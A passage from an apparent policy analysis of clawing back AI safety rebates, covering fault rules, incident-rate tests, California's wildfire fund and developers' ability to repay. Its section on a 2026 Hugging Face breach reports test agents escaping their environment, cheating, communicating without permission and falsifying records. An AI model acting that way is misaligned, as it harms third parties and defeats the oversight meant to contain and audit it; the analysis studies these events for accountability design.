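The state could instead reclaim the money only after an incident that the paid-for safeguard should have prevented. This comes closest to recovering what the state paid for, and it would excuse Firm A for the recruitment tool and, usually, for the hospital's settings. But the state would have to prove that the safeguard should have worked, mostly with evidence that Firm A holds. If the state could prove this in only a third of the cases where it was true, the threat of repayment would justify spending up to $2 million on care. Firms would also have a reason to describe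 their safeguards narrowly when applying for the rebate. For example, a firm that promised only that its system would refuse harmful requests in English would owe nothing after an attack in Portuguese.

With presumed fault, Firm A must repay unless it can show that it kept its promise or that the incident would have happened anyway. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the records. Suppose a careful firm can clear itself after 60 percent of the incidents that depend on care, a careless firm after 20 percent, and either firm after 90 percent of the incidents unrelated to care. The threat of repayment would then justify about $6.3 million of spending on care, slightly more than if the state automatically took the money back after every incident that depends on care and no others.

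If the state had to prove fault, 95 percent of careful firms and 80 percent of careless ones might escape clawback. By the earlier formula for excusing firms, the threat of clawback would then justify only $1.8 million. But under presumed fault, a firm's success may depend as much on its lawyers and filing system as on its care. A small laboratory that worked carefully but kept poor logs would lose.

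Proportional repayment starts from how likely it is that the incident happened because Firm A was careless, and the state reclaims that share of the rebate. The usual name for this figure is the probability of causation:

probability of causation = (chance without care − chance with care) / chance without care.

With Firm A's figures, this is (10 − 4) / 10, or 60 percent. If the state knows that Firm A was careless, it takes back $60 million. A careless firm then expects to lose $6 million and a careful firm expects to lose nothing. The rule therefore gives firms the same incentive to take care as full automatic repayment, which would also take money from careful firms that have an incident.

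The state rarely knows whether a firm was careless. Suppose it believes that half of all firms are careless. After an incident, the chance that the firm was careless rises to 10/14, or 71 percent, and the probability that carelessness caused the incident is 60 percent of that, or 43 percent. The state would take back $43 million from every firm that had an incident, and that threat would justify spending only up to $2.6 million on care. A court that ordered repayment only when carelessness was more likely than not the cause would do worse, because 43 percent is below half and no firm would repay anything.

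The figures in the next table are made up. The rows for the safeguard rule and for proportional repayment assume that the state never blames a firm for an incident unrelated to its care.

| Rule | Average loss to a careful firm | Most that the threat can persuade a firm to spend on care |
|---|---|---|
| Any incident | $23.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Only what the safeguard should have prevented, with proof in a third of cases | $1.3 million | $2 million |
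| Presumed fault | $3.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Proportional repayment, when the state can't observe care | $1.7 million | $2.6 million |

Presumed fault does best in the example because careful firms clear themselves three times as often as careless ones. If both cleared themselves equally often, the rule would do worse than automatic repayment after relevant incidents.

### A rule based on rates

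The state can avoid arguing about single incidents by counting them. Suppose a firm promises that its model will cause no more than two moderate incidents a year on average, such as minor breaches of customers' systems. Even if the firm keeps its promise, some years will be worse than others. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *k* incidents when the average is *m* follows the Poisson formula:

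chance of *k* incidents = exp(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The state has to choose a threshold, and whichever one it chooses, it will sometimes punish a firm that kept its promise and sometimes miss one that broke it.

| Test | Chance of recapture for a firm that averages 2 a year | Chance that a firm averaging 5 a year escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more incidents in one year | 5.3% | 44% |
| 16 or more incidents in five years | 4.9% | 2.2% |

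One year isn't enough to tell a compliant firm from one with two and a half times the promised rate, which goes undetected almost half the time. Over five years, the state can catch nearly every firm with that higher rate while keeping the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant firm at about 5 percent. Applying the one-year test every year for five years is worse. It would also catch nearly all the firms with the higher rate, but it would have a 24 percent chance of flagging a compliant firm at least once.

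The promised incident rate can include the usual number of incidents caused by customers and attackers, so nobody needs to decide who caused each one. But the state has to count incidents per unit of use rather than per year. If a model's use triples, a firm could go from two incidents a year to five even though its model became safer.

Incidents may also come in clusters, because one newly discovered flaw can cause several. Suppose each flaw leads to two incidents and a compliant firm has one flaw a year on average. The firm still averages two incidents a year, but its chance of reaching 16 in five years rises from 5 to 13 percent. The state could reduce this error by counting all the incidents from one flaw as one, but it would then have to investigate causes again.

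Incident rates don't work as a clawback trigger for catastrophes, because a rate is measured over repeated incidents and nobody would wait for a second catastrophe before acting. A single threshold also gives the firm no incentive to prevent further incidents once it has crossed it. A sliding scale, such as a fixed sum due for each incident above 12, would keep some money at stake for longer.

Having to repay a rebate gives firms a reason to hide incidents, and a firm that has five a year but reports two looks the same as a firm that kept its promise. Investigators may also soften their findings, since a harsh report could discourage the next developer from inviting them to investigate.

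### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Suppose OpenAI had earlier received a safety rebate.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Several parties had some responsibility for what followed:

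| What contributed | Who was responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Running highly capable models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that failed to hold them | OpenAI |
| Training that left the models inclined to cheat and to communicate without permission | OpenAI |
| Test tasks that no model could solve, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat | The benchmark's developers, by accident, and OpenAI, which chose to use it |
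| Unknown flaws in outside software that OpenAI ran | The software's maker, and OpenAI for relying on it |
| Login details left exposed on the internet | Users of Hugging Face and other services |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face |

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An internal team noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found a serious compromise and began to repair the system, and testing resumed on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

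OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended and how good its own investigation was. A state would need to know roughly these things before reclaiming a rebate.

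Even within those limits, the evidence was difficult to use. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified some records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment. The investigators also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the breach. They therefore could not replay the incident on the model that caused it, which is the best test of whether a safeguard should have worked.

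The next table shows how each rule would probably treat two rebates that OpenAI might have received. The first is for showing that the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, refuses dangerous cyber requests. The second is for keeping OpenAI's models contained during testing.

| Rule | Rebate for the released model's safeguards | Rebate for containment during testing |
|---|---|---|
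| Any incident | Repay everything | Repay everything |
| Only what the safeguard should have prevented | Repay nothing, because the safeguards were off | Repay everything |
| Presumed fault | Probably repay nothing | Probably repay, because of the earlier warnings |
| Proportional repayment | Repay little or nothing | Repay a large share, with no agreed way to set it |
| Rate of incidents | Depends on the count | Depends on the count |

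The any-incident row is based on a trigger broad enough to cover the breach. Under the SB 53 definition, OpenAI would keep both rebates because, in the state's view, the event fell below the threshold.

OpenAI reports that, in preliminary tests, one of its customer safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result would help OpenAI keep the first rebate but hurt its case for the second, because it suggests that OpenAI had a tool that could have caught the agents and was not using it when the incident occurred. Wijk and colleagues also thought that another customer safeguard, which blocks dangerous cyber requests, would probably have stopped many of the actions, but that question was outside their remit. A rebate agreement should therefore say whether a safeguard must also run when the developer uses or tests the model internally.

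Proportional repayment is hard to apply when several of the contributing failures may each have been necessary. The breach would not have happened without the weak test environment, and perhaps not without the flaws at Hugging Face either. The probability of causation could then be close to 100 percent for both companies, so their shares would add up to nearly 200 percent. When several companies store carbon at one site, the IRS avoids this problem by dividing a leak among them by tonnage, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a breach.

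California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, using an argument similar to the one a state would make under presumed fault. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawmakers writing a presumed-fault rule would have to decide whether that is a defence. If a firm can clear itself by showing that its rivals are no better, the rule won't push anyone to improve on common practice.

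The suit also shows that a rate would be hard to apply. Bonta describes the breach as one of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI gave too little detail about dozens of the others. OpenAI is well under a threshold of 16 if only the breach counts, but far over it if all 80 incidents do.

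Bonta has powers that the invited researchers lacked. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena before suing. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and wants the company to give up profits from the practices he objects to. The penalties alone would reach $100 million at 40,000 violations.

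### California's wildfire fund

California has a working scheme for power lines that combines a safety certificate, a review of fault and capped repayment. Under state law, an electricity company can owe compensation for a fire that its equipment starts even if it wasn't careless. Such claims helped drive Pacific Gas and Electric into bankruptcy in January 2019. That July, the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a fund of roughly $21 billion. About half comes from the shareholders of the state's three large private utilities and half from their customers. After a large fire, the fund helps the utility pay the victims, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews only later whether the utility acted prudently.

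To get a safety certificate, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan and has to tie executives' pay to safety, among other conditions. If it held a valid certificate when the fire started, the commission presumes that it acted reasonably. If a challenger raises "serious doubt," the utility has to prove that it did. A utility that loses must reimburse the fund, but its reimbursements over any three years are capped at 20 percent of its shareholders' investment in its power network. The cap does not apply if the utility lacked a certificate or showed conscious or willful disregard for safety.

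The Eaton fire of January 2025, which killed at least 17 people and destroyed thousands of buildings in and around Altadena, is a severe test of this design. A disused Southern California Edison transmission line was suspected of starting it, and the state had issued the company a certificate only weeks earlier. The certificate is based on the company's plans and management, so it is weak evidence about the condition of one old line, but it still puts the initial burden of proof on the company's critics. The review cannot start until the company resolves most of the claims, which takes years after a fire of this size. Early estimates put the insured losses above $10 billion, so the cap could leave the fund paying most of the bill even if the commission finds against Edison.

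A safety agency could copy the certificate by presuming that a developer was careful if it had passed its latest yearly evaluation. That would weaken the threat of repayment if careless firms passed too. If the presumption let 90 percent of careful firms and 60 percent of careless ones keep their money after an incident, the threat would justify spending $3.6 million on care, compared with $6 million if repayment were automatic. The presumption should therefore depend on something that careless firms find harder to supply, such as complete logs, prompt reports of earlier incidents and a record of how the firm responded to its own alarms. A developer without these would be presumed at fault.

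The cap matters less for a rebate, because Firm A can never owe much more than it received. The exception to the cap is more useful, because under it a developer that ignored clear warnings could owe interest and a penalty as well as the rebate.

Wildfire reviewers can often use equipment that fire investigators have recovered and kept as evidence. AI reviewers would lack that advantage, so Firm A's agreement would have to require the firm to preserve every version of the model and its records until the review ends, and to let the reviewers run those versions.

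## Can a loss-making AI firm repay?

If the reviewers decide that Firm A must return $60 million of its $100 million rebate, as the schedule for investment credits would require in the third year, the state may have trouble collecting it. Many AI developers spend more than they earn, and by July 2029 Firm A may have spent the whole rebate on safety work.

### Why an empty bank account weakens the threat

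A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay what it may come to owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a firm takes too little care because it ignores any part of its liability that it could not pay. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others.

The earlier condition for spending on care still applies to a rebate, except that the amount at risk can't exceed what the firm has left:

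cost of care < (chance of an incident without care − chance with care) × (the bill or the firm's remaining assets, whichever is smaller).

With a $60 million bill and the same 10 and 4 percent chances as before, the threat can persuade Firm A to spend up to $3.6 million on care. If Firm A expects to have only $10 million left when the bill comes due, the figure falls to $600,000. If its debts already exceed its assets, the figure is zero, because anything the state collects comes out of what the other creditors would have received. The state might recover some money from such a firm without having influenced its behavior.

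Firm A can repay the whole rebate on the day it arrives, but it becomes less able to do so as it spends the money. If the rebate only just covers the cost of the safety work, nothing is left to return once that work is paid for. A longer at-risk period therefore has a drawback besides the delay, because it gives the firm more time to run out of money.

The incident can also make the developer insolvent. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of being insolvent in July 2029 if nothing goes wrong, but a 70 percent chance after a serious incident, because customers leave and victims sue. If an insolvent firm pays nothing, a state that relied on the developer's ordinary credit record would expect to collect an average of $54 million of the $60 million, but after an incident the average would be $18 million. Recapture gives owners no extra reason to avoid an incident that destroys the firm,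 because they would lose everything even if the state did not ask for its rebate back.

### Losses without a shortage of cash

An accounting loss is a poor guide to whether a firm can repay. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). But $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments, whose recorded value rose because the company became more valuable. The operating loss was $1.26 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

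What a firm lacks makes a large difference to the state:

| The firm has | Can it repay $60 million in July 2029? |
|---|---|
| No profits, but plenty of cash | Yes. Its losses don't shrink the bill, because section 50 adds recapture to the tax itself, not to the income that losses reduce |
| Little cash, but a business that investors value | Probably, by borrowing or selling shares, though the incident may have made both more expensive |
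| Neither cash nor value | No. The state joins the other creditors |

The two best-known developers both had plenty of cash in late 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026, including pay in shares | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | Plus $2.6 billion in the third quarter | Minus $45 billion expected for 2026 |
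| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | $131.9 billion | More than $100 billion (cash) |
| New money raised in November | About $104.8 billion | About $11 billion, in a round still open |
| Public offering documents | Public since October | Confidential |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable. The company made public its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. US securities rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so an auditor should have checked the 2023 to 2025 figures, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) reproduces. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited. Anthropic raised the new money by selling shares to the public and to seven technology companies, according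 to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By early December it had published no prospectus, so its figures come from investor presentations and unnamed people, and no audit of them has been published. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays the Financial Times' figures for 2025 revenue and for spending of $34 billion. The forecast for 2026 comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which also forecasts that OpenAI will use up another $40 billion in 2027. The cash balance and the larger operating loss are in a Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). A lower loss of $10.9 billion,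 in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), apparently leaves out pay in shares.

Either company could easily repay Firm A's rebate. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $100 million of revenue about every 13 hours. At its expected rate for 2026, OpenAI uses up $60 million of cash in about 12 hours. In theory, $6 million of care is worth as much to a rich company as to a poor one, but OpenAI uses up that much cash in a little over an hour, so a threat of this size may not influence the people who decide when to release a model.

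A state that wanted OpenAI's attention might offer $5 billion instead. The company would then owe $3 billion after an incident in July 2029, and its finances that far ahead are much less certain. According to Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026), a July presentation to investors forecast that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion for 2027 to 2030, far more than the company held in September. Its ability to repay in 2029 therefore depends on investors continuing to fund it or revenue growing as fast as it hopes. Investors have already become more cautious. OpenAI began its latest funding round in September seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by late October it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

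Small private developers seldom publish accounts, so Firm B is an invented example. It has $150 million in January 2027, receives the same $100 million rebate in cash, earns almost nothing and spends $8 million a month. By July 2029 it has spent $240 million and has $10 million left. It could try to raise money for the $60 million bill, but few investors want to buy shares in a small laboratory to fund a repayment to the government after an accident.

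### Whether the firm used, cashed or sold its credit

If the rebate is a tax credit, how much the state can recover depends largely on the credit's form. Suppose Firm A has owed little tax, so it has used only $10 million of its $100 million credit and carries the other $90 million forward. A 60 percent recapture cancels $54 million of the carryforward and collects $6 million in cash. If the credit was refundable, Firm A must repay the full $60 million in cash. If Firm A sold the credit to a bank, the bank owes the tax.

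| | Credit mostly carried forward | Refundable credit | Credit sold to a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Firm A has received by July 2029 | $10 million off its tax | $100 million in cash | Perhaps $92 million in cash |
| Who owes what | Firm A owes $6 million and loses $54 million of unused credit | Firm A owes $60 million | The bank owes $60 million |
| What the state collects if Firm A has nothing left | No cash, but the $54 million cancellation stands | Little or nothing | $60 million |
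| Most that the threat can persuade a solvent Firm A to spend on care | Between $360,000 and $3.6 million | $3.6 million | $3.6 million if Firm A must compensate the bank in full, otherwise nothing |

Cancelling an unused credit is the safest form of recovery because the state never paid the money out. Firm A's carryforward is in effect a retained payment, which the firm can't spend, hide, or lose to other creditors before the state cancels it. For the same reason, though, the credit hasn't paid for any engineers. A developer with no tax bill in 2027 has to fund its safety work from other sources and hope to use the credit in a profitable year. This form of incentive therefore avoids most of the collection problem but gives very little help to the firms that most need it.

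Losing $54 million in unused credit is also a weaker threat than repaying $54 million in cash. If Firm A never expects to owe much tax, the unused credit is worthless to it, so recapture costs it only the $6 million in cash and justifies the $360,000 of care in the table. If it values unused credit at 25 cents on the dollar, recapture costs it $19.5 million and justifies about $1.2 million of care. Recapture justifies $3.6 million of care only if Firm A expects to use the whole credit soon.

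A refundable credit solves the financing problem but makes the money hard to recover. Under the refundable AI security credit that Haykel suggests, Firm B would spend the cash on safety work and have too little left to repay the state when it reclaimed the credit.

Selling the credit to a bank would give the developer cash early and the state a solvent debtor. But a promise from Firm B to compensate the bank after a recapture would be almost worthless, so the bank would lower its price, demand insurance, or refuse to buy. If the bank expects a 10 percent chance of losing $60 million and can't recover any of it from Firm B, it will offer at least $6 million less. Careful firms would again pay for careless ones unless the bank could tell them apart. Selling a safety credit would also require a new law, because the existing permission covers only certain energy credits.

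### Where the state stands in a bankruptcy

When an American company goes bankrupt, creditors share what is left in a fixed order. Lenders with collateral, such as a bank with a claim on the company's servers, take the proceeds of that collateral first. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by priority claims, which include some wages and recent income taxes. Ordinary creditors share whatever remains in proportion to what the company owes them, and shareholders come last.

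How much the state recovers in bankruptcy depends on the legal form of the rebate. Because recapture is an increase in tax, the state's claim would probably rank with recent income taxes, ahead of ordinary creditors. A clawback under a grant agreement is an ordinary debt unless the agency took collateral when it made the grant. Suppose a bankrupt developer's assets bring in $200 million, lenders with collateral take $150 million and the proceedings cost $20 million. That leaves $30 million, and the developer owes its ordinary creditors $400 million. If the state has a $60 million tax claim and nobody else has priority, it collects the whole $30 million. If it has a $60 million clawback claim instead, it shares the $30 million with the ordinary creditors in proportion to what each is owed and collects about $3.9 million.

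Calling a charge a tax doesn't guarantee this rank. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1996, in the bankruptcy of the steel company CF&I, that a charge Congress had labelled a tax was a penalty and ranked with ordinary debts. Recapture looks less like a penalty, since it only takes back money the firm received. The surcharges in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan would be more vulnerable to being treated as penalties.

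A state may recover little from a failed company. Evergreen Solar filed for bankruptcy in August 2011, and Massachusetts expected to recover only about 14 percent of its direct grants to the company. At that rate, Firm A's state would get back about $8.6 million of its $60 million. Evergreen owned a factory, but an AI developer that rents its computers has mainly its staff, who can leave, and its models, which may be worth much less after a serious incident.

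A developer that collapsed with even a small fraction of Anthropic's contract commitments would also owe its suppliers far more than it owed the state. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months of the end of September.

A bankruptcy court can also let a buyer take a company's assets free of its debts, so another developer could acquire Firm A's model and keep running it while the state's claim stays with an empty company. Outside bankruptcy, a larger rival could hire Firm A's staff and license its model without buying the company. The rebate agreement could treat either deal as a trigger, much as selling a building triggers recapture, and require the buyer to take over the at-risk part of the rebate. A bankruptcy court might refuse to enforce such a clause.

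Bankruptcy can also end the duty to repay before an incident happens. US bankruptcy law covers debts that depend on future events, so a developer that restructured in 2028 might no longer have to repay its rebate after an incident in 2029. To protect itself, the state would have to file a claim before any money was owed, and the court would have to estimate the claim's value.

### Offsets, guarantees and insurance

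The cheapest remedy is to deduct what the firm owes from later payments. If Firm A expects $20 million a year in new rebates, the state can withhold them for three years and recover its $60 million without asking Firm A for cash. At 5 percent interest, the delay costs the state about $5.5 million. But the firm can avoid the deduction by not applying for the rebates, and then the state gets neither its money nor the new safety work. Deducting from payments unrelated to safety, such as government contracts or ordinary tax refunds, avoids this problem. Neither kind of deduction works if the firm collapses, because there will be no later payments.

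A developer that belongs to a rich group can offer a parent guarantee, a promise by the parent company to pay if the developer can't. This costs the group almost nothing and gives the state a much stronger debtor. But independent laboratories have no parent, and their investors are unlikely to offer guarantees, since limited liability is a large part of why they invest. Observer reports that Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares that generally carry no votes. Neither would normally owe anything if Anthropic failed to repay a rebate. A guarantee is also weak if the parent's fortunes depend on the same model, because a disaster could then ruin both companies.

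Firm B could instead buy recapture insurance, which would pay the state if a trigger occurred. Unlike a surety, the insurer would not ask Firm B to reimburse it. The insurer would expect to pay $2.4 million if the chance of a $60 million bill were 4 percent, and $6 million if it were 10 percent. Firm B's premium would be that amount plus a margin. As with a bond for a firm without assets, Firm B would have less reason to be careful unless its premium depended on its care.

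An insurance policy can lapse just as the risk rises, because a firm in trouble stops paying premiums. The state could prevent this by making Firm B pay the premiums for the entire at-risk period out of its rebate in January 2027. Insurers also refuse some claims, for example where the customer caused the loss on purpose or hid what it knew when it bought the policy. These refusals would affect some of the developers from which the state would most want to recover money. The state can ask for a policy that pays it regardless of the firm's conduct, but such a policy will cost more, if anyone sells it.

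### Proving the ability to pay

US nuclear operators have a duty similar to an AI developer's duty to repay. Each operator buys private insurance for its own site. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the large reactors must each pay an additional "deferred premium" in yearly instalments. An operator may owe nothing for decades and then owe a large sum because of another operator's accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, therefore requires each operator to show that it could pay a year's instalment. The operator can do this with a surety bond, a letter of credit, a credit line, securities held by a third party, or a certified yearly statement showing enough cash flow or reserves.

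A state could ask rebate recipients for the same kind of proof each January. Anthropic could satisfy the requirement at almost no cost, while Firm B would have to show that it could cover the part of the rebate still at risk:

| January | Amount at risk | Firm B's cash | Firm B's cash minus the next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $80 million | $154 million | $58 million |
| 2029 | $60 million | $58 million | Less than nothing |

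Firm B would pass a test based only on cash in the bank in 2028. It would fall $2 million short in January 2029, when it had about seven months of spending left. A test that first subtracted a year's spending would reveal the problem twelve months earlier, while Firm B still had enough cash to buy a bond or set money aside in a separate account.

Utilities have steady customers and predictable bills, so a yearly statement is reasonable evidence of what they can pay. AI developers' forecasts change much faster. In February, OpenAI expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026, and by December it expected to use up $45 billion, according to IT之家. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните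 приходи* (2026). A safety agency should therefore count money the firm already has and give little weight to projected revenue.

The state also needs a useful response when a firm fails the test. Demanding the rebate back at once could cause the collapse the state feared and would punish a firm that had done nothing unsafe. Requiring the firm to put part of its remaining cash into a separate account is milder, but it shortens the time the firm can survive. Neither option is good for a firm with only seven months of cash left. The state would do better to run the test before it pays the rebate, and to pay in instalments if the firm is likely to fail the test.

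### Sharing the bill among developers

The nuclear scheme could also be a model for a pool in which developers that take rebates promise to cover one another's unpaid bills. Suppose ten developers join, each has a 4 percent chance of an incident that costs it $60 million, and 70 percent of such firms can't pay. The expected unpaid bill is then about $1.7 million per member, which is roughly what joining costs each firm. If one member has an incident and can't pay, the other nine pay about $6.7 million each.

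The pool pays only if enough members survive. If five of the ten fail at once because one new attack defeats all their safeguards, the other five owe $60 million each on top of any bills of their own, and some of them may then fail too. The nuclear industry spreads deferred premiums over dozens of reactors, but far fewer companies build the most capable AI models.

Members also pay for each other's mistakes. A developer whose chance of an incident is 10 percent instead of 4 adds about $280,000 to the expected cost of each of the other nine, so they would prefer to keep that developer out or make it improve. US nuclear operators have an industry body, founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, that inspects its members' plants. AI developers would find inspections harder, because an inspector would need the records they most want to hide from rivals, and $280,000 is a small incentive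 to share them. Competition authorities might also object to rivals deciding who may join.

Large developers would end up guaranteeing small ones. They could easily afford to, but would have little reason to volunteer, and without them the pool would consist of firms like Firm B. Governments would probably have to make membership compulsory for every developer above a certain size, including those that never claimed a rebate. This would be more like a levy on the industry than a condition on a payment.

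### Repaying in shares

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed that AI companies pay a tax in their own shares instead of cash. Recapture could work the same way, so that a valuable firm without cash could settle its bill at once. Firm A would issue $60 million of new shares to the state, leaving its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic's share offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so $60 million would be 0.004 percent of the company. For a laboratory worth $400 million, it would be 15 percent, a substantial loss of ownership for its founders.

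If a state accepts shares as repayment, someone has to set their price. Listed shares have a market price, but it can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97, so a state that accepted $60 million of them at the opening price would have had about $52 million by the evening. A private company has only the price that investors paid in its last funding round, which predates the incident. If the laboratory's value fell from $400 million to $200 million and the state still used the old figure, it would receive 15 percent of the company for its $60 million, and that stake would be worth $30 million. An independent valuation after the incident would be fairer, but it takes time, and the valuer would have to guess the cost of lawsuits not yet filed.

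Owning the shares gives the state an interest in good news about the company, as an Intel-style exchange would. The state can reduce this conflict of interest by taking non-voting shares and selling them on a fixed schedule, or by passing them to a fund that has no role in safety decisions. But shares in small private companies are hard to sell, so the state might hold them for years.

Payment in shares works for a firm that is short of cash but still viable. If the incident destroys the firm, the shares are worthless, and the state is worse off than if it had kept its tax claim, because shares rank behind ordinary creditors and the tax claim would have ranked ahead of them.
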